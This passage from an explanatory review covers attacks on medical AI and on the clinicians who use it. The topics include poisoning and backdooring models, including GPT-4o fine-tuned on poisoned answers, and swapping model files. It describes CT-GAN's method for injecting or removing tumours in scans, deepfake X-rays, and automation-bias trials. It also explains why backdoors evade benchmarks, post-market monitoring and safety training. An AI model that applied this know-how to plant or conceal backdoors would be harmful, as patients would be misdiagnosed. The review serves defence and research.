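Standard medical exam questions would not have revealed the poisoning. Yang and colleagues used three sets of medical questions to compare GPT-4o models trained on clean and poisoned answers. Most scores differed by less than four percentage points, though one was 6.5 points lower after poisoning. The model that ordered unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three sets.

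Abtahi and colleagues use their estimates to construct eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an employee with access to a hospital's PACS adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a million that a company will use to retrain a pneumonia detector. The new version misses the disease in patients from a particular demographic group, and doctors attribute the errors to known disparities in health care. The researchers rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. None is rated high, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi answered "No" when asked whether the paper suggested that such attacks were already happening.

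### Changes to a finished model

Besides corrupting the training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor by inserting malicious code or altering a model's weights directly, according to *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025). Chang and colleagues expect direct changes to come mainly from the company that supplies the model, because it controls the weights. Criminals and business competitors are more likely to get at part of the training data. Security research in medicine usually assumes that suppliers might pry into patients' data but won't tamper with the model.

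Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, are more concerned about models that anyone can download. Hospitals have good reason to use them, since running a model on their own computers keeps patient data in the building. But an attacker can download the same model, edit its weights to insert false information, and publish the altered copy, which can score the same as the original on standard tests. Goh and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived three common kinds of safety training, so a hospital can't assume that further training will remove one. Their paper is a viewpoint and doesn't include an experiment on a hospital's model. They recommend that suppliers document where a model came from and every change made to it.

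An intruder who can write to the server could instead replace the model file after the hospital has installed it. The attacker could prepare the substitute elsewhere, without the original training data. The hospital's earlier tests would then have been done on a model it no longer runs. Software can catch the swap by calculating a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the hash of the approved file. This check fails if the attacker can also change the stored hash of the approved file.

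Checking the model file's hash would not reveal a changed threshold if the software stores the threshold in a separate settings file. If someone had raised the threshold in the IDx-DR trial just enough to miss 20 more of the 198 people with the disease, sensitivity would have fallen from 87.4% to 77.3%. Repeating the original accuracy test would expose the change because, unlike a backdoor, it affects ordinary images.

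### What audits and monitoring could reveal

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can hinder the audits that would reveal poisoning. In their most elaborate example, 200 to 500 people pose as patients over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Software transcribes the visits into health records, and a hospital later trains its diagnostic models on those records. Ordinary fraud checks would find nothing because the visits are real and the bills are accurate. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

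An investigator would have to compare many patients' records to notice the pattern. The American privacy law HIPAA allows this for research or hospital operations under certain conditions, but Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid it because they fear breaking the rules. The European Union's GDPR also restricts automated analysis of health data. The hospital may therefore need evidence of an attack before it can justify the analysis that would provide that evidence.

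The researchers acknowledge that both laws permit some processing for security and describe the difficulties as operational hurdles that institutions can overcome. This is their own reading of the law, and they gave the fake-patient scenario a low confidence rating. The argument also applies to some attacks more than others, since a hospital can test an X-ray classifier on its own images without linking patients' histories. In federated learning, hospitals deliberately keep their images from one another, which also hides any poisoned ones.

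Post-market monitoring, which tracks a product's performance after release, could reveal a backdoor only if the attacker used it often or in a recognisable pattern. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 people with pneumonia each month and its software normally misses about 100 of them. That number would typically vary by about 10 through chance alone. If an attacker used the trigger on five patients, the expected number of misses would rise to about 105, which is within the normal variation. Fifty triggered images would raise it to about 145, which should prompt an investigation. The hospital would also need another way to learn who had pneumonia, such as later scans or laboratory tests.

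Five extra misses might stand out if they all came from one X-ray machine or one member of staff. Someone reviewing the missed cases together might also spot the same white square in each. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Nwadike and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray model and showed that explanation tools could help identify it. These tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They would be less useful if the trigger were a faint pattern over the whole image.

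Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurements of real cases, that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and possibly years when many institutions share a model. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after release and to report serious incidents. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet that this could make problems easier to detect, but that preventing them would remain harder. If the trigger is a demographic feature, investigators could find it fairly quickly by comparing errors across patient groups, but they would still have to work out whether someone had planted the bias or the model had learned it from ordinary data.

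## Reader studies: can specialists see that an image was altered?

Audits and monitoring check for errors across many patients, but for a single patient, the remaining safeguard is usually a specialist who examines the image. Researchers test this safeguard with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled conditions.

### What a specialist can notice

An attacker can add faint noise to an image, edit the anatomy it shows, or fabricate the whole picture. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out that these methods leave a specialist with different clues.

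Noise of the kind PGD calculates makes the model misclassify an image but leaves the patient's real condition visible. A dermatologist looking at an altered image of a melanoma probably won't see the noise, but will still see the melanoma and can notice that the software's answer doesn't fit. This requires someone to read the image and trust that reading over the software's.

Edited anatomy can fool both the model and the specialist. If someone has removed a tumour from a scan, a radiologist who reads the scan perfectly will classify the patient as healthy, and so will the software. The only clue in the image is a flaw in the editing. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) explain in *CT-GAN* why older forgery methods tend to leave such flaws. A tumour copied from elsewhere in the same scan is a duplicate, which radiologists may notice because they look closely at every tumour they find. A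 tumour copied from another patient's scan carries the noise pattern of the scanner used for that patient.

A fabricated image has no original to compare it with, so the specialist has to notice that it looks wrong or that it conflicts with what the clinic already knows about the patient. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch fabrications by checking them against clinical notes and earlier images. That should work for a patient with a long record at the hospital, but not for someone with no record there who submits a single X-ray with an insurance claim.

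Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that alterations are hardest to catch in borderline cases. Suppose a retinal photograph shows just enough damage for a referral, and an attacker removes two small spots of bleeding. The edit is tiny, so it has few flaws, and a specialist who remembers the eye as slightly worse will probably attribute the difference to judgement. An edit that made a healthy retina look badly diseased would be much harder to explain that way.

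### Tumours added to and removed from lung scans

A CT scanner uses X-rays to picture the body as a stack of cross-sections. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. That was far too many for the image generators of 2019, so Mirsky and colleagues redrew only a small block of the scan.

CT-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training improves both, until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real ones. In CT-GAN, the generator receives a block of lung 32 voxels a side with a 16-voxel cube missing from the middle, and it fills the hole to match the surroundings, a technique called in-painting.

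The generator's training images determine what it puts in the hole. The researchers trained one generator only on blocks with large nodules (round growths 10 to 16 mm across), so it fills every hole with a large nodule. They trained another only on blocks with harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills every hole with healthy-looking lung. They made 11,323 training examples for the first generator by flipping, shifting and rotating just 169 real nodules from a free collection of scans. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

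To alter a scan, the program first picks a location. It then cuts out the block, blanks the centre and has the generator fill it. Resizing the block blurs it slightly, so the program adds noise that it has measured in the same scan. Finally, it blends the new block with the old one, voxel by voxel:

result = *W* × new + (1 − *W*) × old

The weight *W* falls toward 0 at the edge of the block, which avoids a visible seam. It also depends on density, and is close to 1 for solid tissue and 0 for air. When the program adds a tumour, it copies in the tumour and leaves the air around it almost unchanged. It can repeat this to add up to four tumours, or to remove every nodule larger than 3 mm. It needs no human guidance, so an attacker could run it as malware inside a hospital. Mirsky and colleagues also intercepted scans in a real hospital, with its permission.

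They then asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to read 100 scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the experiment while reading the first 80. The table combines their readings.

| Scans in the blind trial | Number | Radiologists' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unaltered | 10 | Healthy in 30 of 30 |
| Cancer, unaltered | 10 | Cancer in 29 of 30 |
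| Healthy, cancer added | 30 | Cancer in 89 of 90 |
| Cancer, all nodules removed | 30 | Healthy in 81 of 90 |

The radiologists were almost perfect on the unaltered scans, so carelessness does not explain their errors on the altered ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where it had been injected. Mirsky and colleagues report a 94% success rate for removal, but the figure in their table of patients is 90%. They also say that a lung cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition misdiagnosed every tampered patient. According to the table, however, the model found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules they had removed.

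When the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist reported noticing anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been. The radiologists agreed that a third of the fake tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. More experienced radiologists judged the fake tumours to be more malignant.

For the last 20 scans, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, though each percentage is based on only 15 readings, from five scans of each kind. The warning helped more with added tumours, and one radiologist spotted a pattern that revealed several of them. Removals were harder to find because a removed tumour leaves nothing to examine. The three radiologists recognised 2 of the 30 removals they judged, and wrongly suspected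 a removal in 5 places where there had been nothing to remove. They also reported low confidence, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a radiologist this unsure might not report an alteration at all.

Newer generators have not made alterations easier to spot. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024), four radiologists examined 240 CT scans for each of three organs, half with real tumours and half with synthetic ones. They could move through each scan in three dimensions, and they knew some tumours were synthetic. Two radiologists recognised fewer than 40% of the synthetic tumours. The researchers made these tumours to help train detection software, but an attacker could use them the same way as CT-GAN's.

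### Mammograms with cancer drawn in or painted out

Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on mammograms (breast X-rays). They trained a classifier on images from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and two GANs that redraw a mammogram so that it looks cancerous or healthy. The classifier was mediocre on unaltered test images, with an AUROC of 0.82. It recognised only 44 of 74 images of cancer and 319 of 364 healthy ones.

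The researchers then altered the images that the classifier had classified correctly. After they removed the cancer from the 44 cancerous images, it classified 42 of them as healthy. After they added cancer to the 319 healthy images, it classified 209 of them as cancerous. In total, the attack changed 251 of the 363 correct results, or 69.1%.

The classifier separated the fake cancers from the fake healthy images with an AUROC of 0.94, better than it did with real ones. Measured against the patients' true diagnoses, the AUROC would be 0.06, an almost complete reversal. The GANs may have exaggerated the features that the classifier relies on, making the fakes clearer examples of cancer and health than the real images.

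Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real. They did not make diagnoses, so the results don't show how often the fakes would have misled them about a patient. In the main test, each radiologist saw 436 images, half of them fake. They then trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and a map of the differences, with no further explanation. After the training, they judged 440 new images. The table shows the share of each type they identified correctly before and after the training.

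| Radiologist's experience | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience became better at telling real images from fake ones, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise. The radiologist with 13 years mostly became more suspicious, catching more fakes but also rejecting more real images, and was right 58% of the time before the training and 57% after. The least experienced radiologist fell from 53% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. An explanation of what to look for might have worked better.

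Suspicion alone can lead radiologists to reject real images. In an earlier session, the five radiologists saw 100 real mammograms without knowing whether any were fake, and three of them accepted only 53% to 60% as real. The images had a lower resolution than the radiologists were used to, which may have made some look artificial. Extra time did not help much in the main test, where the two radiologists who spent the longest were the least accurate.

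### X-rays made by ChatGPT

Training a GAN takes data and expertise, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to generate a fake X-ray. *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists would notice such images. The study included 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them fake, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

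The test had three phases. In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and diagnosed each one, without knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made half of them. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The 41% is the share of radiologists who realised that there were fakes, although some news reports could give the impression that it is the share of fakes they spotted. According to *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026), 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

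The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study and asked the radiologists to sort the X-rays into real and fake. Their mean accuracy was 75%, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. In the third phase, the radiologists sorted 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a generator that specialises in chest X-rays, and were right 70% of the time. The difference between the two phases could be due to chance.

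Individual scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others, perhaps because many of the clues were in the bones. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologists most often pointed to overly smooth bones (47% of cases), uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman says the fakes tend to look too perfect, with very straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures.

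Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection. If that refers to the second phase, the radiologists must have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake to average 75%.

Four language models did the same sorting task. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time on its own images, and GPT-5 about 83%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, not much better than guessing. No model detected every fake. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so some of its success probably came from recognising the style of its own output. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. Their successors may do better, but newer image generators may also make fakes that are harder to detect.

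The radiologists' results for diagnosis differed from their results for sorting real X-rays from fakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*, reports that they diagnosed both kinds with about 92% accuracy. For a fake, an accurate diagnosis means only that the radiologist saw the fracture GPT-4o had drawn, because there was no patient with a broken bone.

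Recognising a fake is therefore a separate skill from reaching the right diagnosis. A radiologist can correctly diagnose a patient from an image with added noise without suspecting an attack. But when the anatomy has been edited or fabricated, reading the image well leads to the diagnosis the attacker intended. This helps to explain why CT-GAN reliably fooled good radiologists, and why experience did not help readers in the X-ray study spot the fakes.

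### Real X-rays edited with a prompt

The fake X-rays in that study did not show real patients. A fake made from a real person's X-ray is more dangerous because most of the picture is believable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer general-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google to compare the two approaches in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They took findings from 320 real radiology reports of an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. The generators produced an X-ray from the text alone, or from the text and a healthy X-ray of someone else of the same sex and similar age.

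Four radiologists judged 1,600 images one at a time, 1,280 of them fake. The table shows the share of fakes they recognised.

| Image generator | Made from text alone | Made from a healthy person's X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |

Overall, the radiologists recognised 56% of the fakes made from text and 34% of those made from a real X-ray. They called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake. Fakes showing pneumothorax were the easiest to spot, perhaps because generators do not reliably draw the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

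The radiologists also disagreed about which images were fake. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce), was 0.31 for the images made from text and only 0.13 for those made from a real X-ray. If the fakes had shared an obvious flaw, the radiologists would have flagged the same ones. With so little agreement, a hospital could not determine whether an image was fake just by asking a second radiologist.

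The researchers then showed each radiologist the edited images that radiologist had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the disease. The radiologists picked out the fake in 79% of the pairs with OpenAI images and 84% of the pairs with Google images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The flaws were visible, but the radiologists needed a real X-ray for comparison. They also knew that one image in each pair was fake, which nobody in a clinic would know.

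Wang and colleagues told the radiologists which disease each image was supposed to show, but did not check whether the generators had drawn it correctly. The study therefore measures only how well the images passed as genuine, and some may have looked real without showing the disease convincingly.

### Skin and retinal images

Most tests with skin and retinal images use pictures that researchers generated to train software or students, so they measure realism and do not imitate an attack. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists sorted 100 real and 100 synthetic dermoscopic images of melanoma. Both co-authored the paper, but neither had seen the synthetic images before.

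*RetinaLogos* (2025) tested a program that generates retinal photographs from written captions. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* tested one that generates them from details such as a patient's age and how long the patient has had diabetes. The table gives the share of each type of image that the specialists identified correctly.

| Images | Reader | Fakes | Real images |
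|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | Dermatologist 1 | 91% | 51% |
| Melanomas | Dermatologist 2 | 54% | 70% |
| Retinas, from captions | Ophthalmologists | 38% | 64% |
| Retinas, from patient details | Senior grader | 100% | 100% |
| Retinas, from patient details | Junior grader | 28% | 96% |

Dermatologist 1 detected 91% of the fakes but also called about half the real melanomas fake (last column), so much of the 91% came from a general readiness to say "fake". The ophthalmologists who judged the captioned images accepted real and synthetic photographs as real at almost the same rate (64% and 62%), so they could hardly tell them apart. The senior grader made no mistakes. Both graders noticed blood vessels that were unnaturally straight or angular and that branched illogically, but only the senior one seems to have used these clues consistently.

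Experience helped that grader but may not help in general. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of faces with vitiligo, a disease that turns patches of skin white, including one made by ChatGPT. Eight of nine trainees identified the fake, but only 8 of 22 experienced dermatologists did, and all three of the leading vitiligo experts thought it was real.

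Once they knew the answer, all three experts pointed out that the hair in the white patches had kept its colour, although vitiligo usually turns it white. None of the trainees mentioned this. They described odd texture or a general sense that something was off. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the experts recognised the disease so quickly that they never checked the image itself for signs of alteration.

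The evidence for this idea is a single image. The trainees' overall accuracy of 63.9% implies that they called 12 of their 27 real photographs fake, so they were partly just suspicious. The experts did even worse, calling six of nine real photographs fake. Younger doctors may be more used to AI-generated pictures.

The closest retinal counterpart to CT-GAN is *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered real photographs of healthy retinas to show diabetic retinopathy, and diseased ones to look healthy, for use in teaching. Their method is closely related to the attacks that add noise, because it uses a classifier's gradient to push the image toward the other diagnosis. An ordinary classifier's gradient can produce changes too faint to see, while the gradient of a classifier trained to resist attacks produces visible signs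 of disease. The researchers combined both kinds of gradient with a diffusion model, which keeps the picture realistic, and a penalty for changing the original too much.

Ophthalmologists and AI researchers could not pick out an edited photograph from among real ones. Specialists could also diagnose the edited photographs about as well as real ones, so the added or removed signs of disease were convincing. The photographs were only 224 pixels a side, much smaller than those specialists normally examine, and flaws might show at full size. Even so, software often shrinks retinal photographs to about this size before classifying them.

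The same method worked less well on OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, and the experts identified the edited scans more often than chance. However, *Assessment of synthetic post-therapeutic OCT images using the generative adversarial network* used a GAN to predict how a swollen retina would look after treatment, and two specialists were right only 56% and 44% of the time. The quality of the generator seems to matter more than the type of scan.

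A chatbot can also make retinal photographs. Taloni and colleagues (*AI deepfake*, 2025) asked GPT-4o for a healthy retina and got an image that looked authentic at first glance, but its background was too even and its blood vessels crossed unnaturally. The result was more realistic when they uploaded a real photograph and asked for one as similar as possible. They did not test the images on other readers. The improvement matches what Wang and colleagues found for chest X-rays.

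### Rare fakes and missing records

Fakes made up half to four-fifths of the images in most of these tests. They would presumably be very rare in a hospital, so an image that a radiologist flagged would be far less likely to be fake. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 96% of the images that the radiologists flagged were fake, because most of the images in the test were. If one chest X-ray in 10,000 were edited and radiologists performed exactly as they did in the test, then out of 100,000 X-rays they would flag about 3 of the 10 edited ones and 7,600 real ones. Only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct, and the hospital would soon stop investigating them.

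In practice, radiologists who aren't expecting fakes would flag far fewer images of either kind. The first phase of the X-ray study and the blind trial of CT-GAN come closest to this situation, since the readers did not know what the researchers were testing. But half the X-rays and three-quarters of the CT scans were fake, so the readers had dozens of chances to notice something, while a radiologist whose hospital receives one altered scan in a year has only one.

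The small number of readers adds to the uncertainty. Three radiologists tested CT-GAN and five judged the mammograms. The best of those five caught more than twice as many fakes as the worst, so a different five could have produced a very different range.

Hospital radiologists have an advantage over the readers in these experiments, who mostly judged images without the patient's history or earlier scans. Earlier scans should expose many fabrications, but they are less useful against CT-GAN, which changes only a small block of the patient's own scan. A tumour that was absent last year is not in itself evidence of tampering, because patients develop new tumours. Mirsky and colleagues could also control the size of an added tumour, so an attacker could make it seem to grow from one scan to the next.

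As in retinal screening, later tests are more likely to expose added disease than removed disease. An attacker who added a fake tumour would probably also have to falsify a biopsy or another scan to maintain the deception.

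## Trials of how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

When an attack leaves the disease visible in the image, the patient's safety depends on whether the clinician trusts their own reading over the software's confident wrong answer. Researchers test this by giving clinicians cases with known diagnoses, showing them wrong advice on some of them, and measuring how much worse they do.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves or used a product's ordinary mistakes. The results still matter for misdetection attacks, because the clinician sees the same false result whatever caused it.

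### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A clinician can show it by acting on the software's false finding, or by not looking closely because the software found nothing.

Deferring to the software saves clinicians effort, because checking a result properly can take as much work as reaching it. A clinician who checks everything therefore saves little time. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) note in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* that clinicians who rely too much on a system do less to find and verify information themselves.

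Doctors typically look at a case before asking a colleague's opinion, but software can display its answer first, which can make its errors more misleading. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a diagnosis seen early acts as an anchor, leading the doctor to look for features that fit it instead of examining the whole image with an open mind.

Earlier correct results also build trust, and people who trust a system scrutinise it less. This is sensible up to a point. Suppose a clinician is right 85% of the time and the software 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the software is right about 77% of the time, so the clinician should usually defer to it. But the 95% figure describes ordinary cases and does not apply to falsified results, and the clinician cannot tell which kind of case is on the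 screen.

Time pressure probably adds to the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Khera and colleagues, who expect the usual pressure on clinicians to worsen errors from automation bias. Clinicians may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologist Thomas Dratsch says making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce the bias.

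These explanations are plausible, but few of the experiments test them one at a time. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, gave one group 45 seconds per case and another no limit. The two groups also saw different cases, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### Mammograms and brain scans

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system whose suggestions the researchers controlled. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

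| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade for two or three on average, and the very experienced ones for five or six. With correct suggestions, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known which radiologists were most likely to be misled. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that leads to unnecessary biopsies.

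These figures probably overstate the harm to patients, because a radiologist who gives grade 1 instead of grade 2 is counted as wrong even though both grades mean benign. The radiologists also never graded mammograms without suggestions, so the table doesn't show the harm of wrong advice separately from the benefit of right advice or from any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

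A smaller study used real software and did include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The 60 mammograms in the final test included 14 with cancers that the software had missed. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software.

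Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers with the software fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47 without it) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). This fits the idea that people search less carefully when the software finds nothing, but such small changes may explain only part of the drop.

On 14 mammograms where the software had flagged something harmless, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three weak warnings. The readers may have become more reluctant to mark anything in the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, so it may explain some of the 32-point fall in sensitivity. If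 the pattern holds in clinics, radiologists would catch many false positives but often miss a hidden cancer.

False alarms misled readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. The experiment compared readings with and without AI on scans where the software had wrongly flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

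Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, as is standard. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and required 44% less reading work. Sánchez treats such trials as much stronger evidence than the experiments in which AI gives wrong advice, which are mostly small and simulated and cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is. This benefit gives clinicians a reason to trust the software, and an attacker would exploit that trust.

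### Chest X-rays

Gaube and colleagues tested whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled it as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

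Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final diagnosis, either for them or for the other physicians. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Doctors who say they distrust AI may follow it anyway, so a survey of their opinions could mislead readers about how they would act.

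Individuals differed a great deal:

| Result on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |

Two X-rays are very little evidence for calling the people in the bottom row "susceptible", as Gaube and colleagues do. Some of them would probably have missed the disease without any advice, since on two of the X-rays it lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook it. Participants never diagnosed an X-ray without advice, so the researchers could not tell which doctors the advice had misled and which would have been wrong anyway.

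Doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Some evidently had doubts but followed the advice anyway. A safeguard might therefore help, such as requiring an unsure doctor to get a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the software's answer.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured clinicians' accuracy without AI and tested whether they would catch a model's errors if they could see an explanation of its answer. The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. AuntMinnieEurope gives a larger total of 572 participants.

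The cases described patients with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one, whose errors follow a pattern and are not random.

| Help given | Accuracy |
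|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points, much more than the standard model raised it. The explanations recovered about two of those points, which could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be systematically biased against groups of patients. Of these trials, this one most closely imitates a poisoned model that misses disease in one group, although nobody had poisoned the model and the clinicians read written descriptions of cases rather than seeing patients on a ward.

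### Skin lesions

In many experiments on skin images, clinicians give their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues had 302 people, mostly dermatologists, sort images into seven diagnoses, both alone and with a neural network's estimate of how probable each diagnosis was. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% with these estimates.

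The researchers then showed 155 people some altered estimates. When the network gave the right diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Genuine estimates had improved accuracy by a median of 9.5%, but the altered ones reduced it by a median of 6.3%. People at every level of experience were susceptible. Tschandl and colleagues argue that people who trust the software enough to benefit from it will also follow it when it is wrong.

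In the main experiment, experts who disagreed with the network switched to another diagnosis 30% of the time when they were confident in their first answer and 54% of the time when they were not. The researchers estimated confidence from response time, so these figures are approximate. Beginners tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

Doctors with no specialist training in skin disease may not know enough to challenge the software's answer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 online survey, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with it. Those who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

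The best opposing evidence comes from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), in which 223 dermatologists, averaging 15 years of experience, judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Each dermatologist first gave an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made its answers wrong for 5 of the 24 images.

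The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). For these doctors, too little reliance on AI did more damage than too much. The researchers' counts also give accuracy before and after the advice:

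| AI's advice | Number of answers | Right before the advice | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |

The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 7 points. Much of the 27-point gap in the last column existed before the advice was given, because the five images with wrong advice happened to be harder. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has no accuracy figures from before the advice, so its gap of up to 60 points may also be larger than the drop the advice caused.

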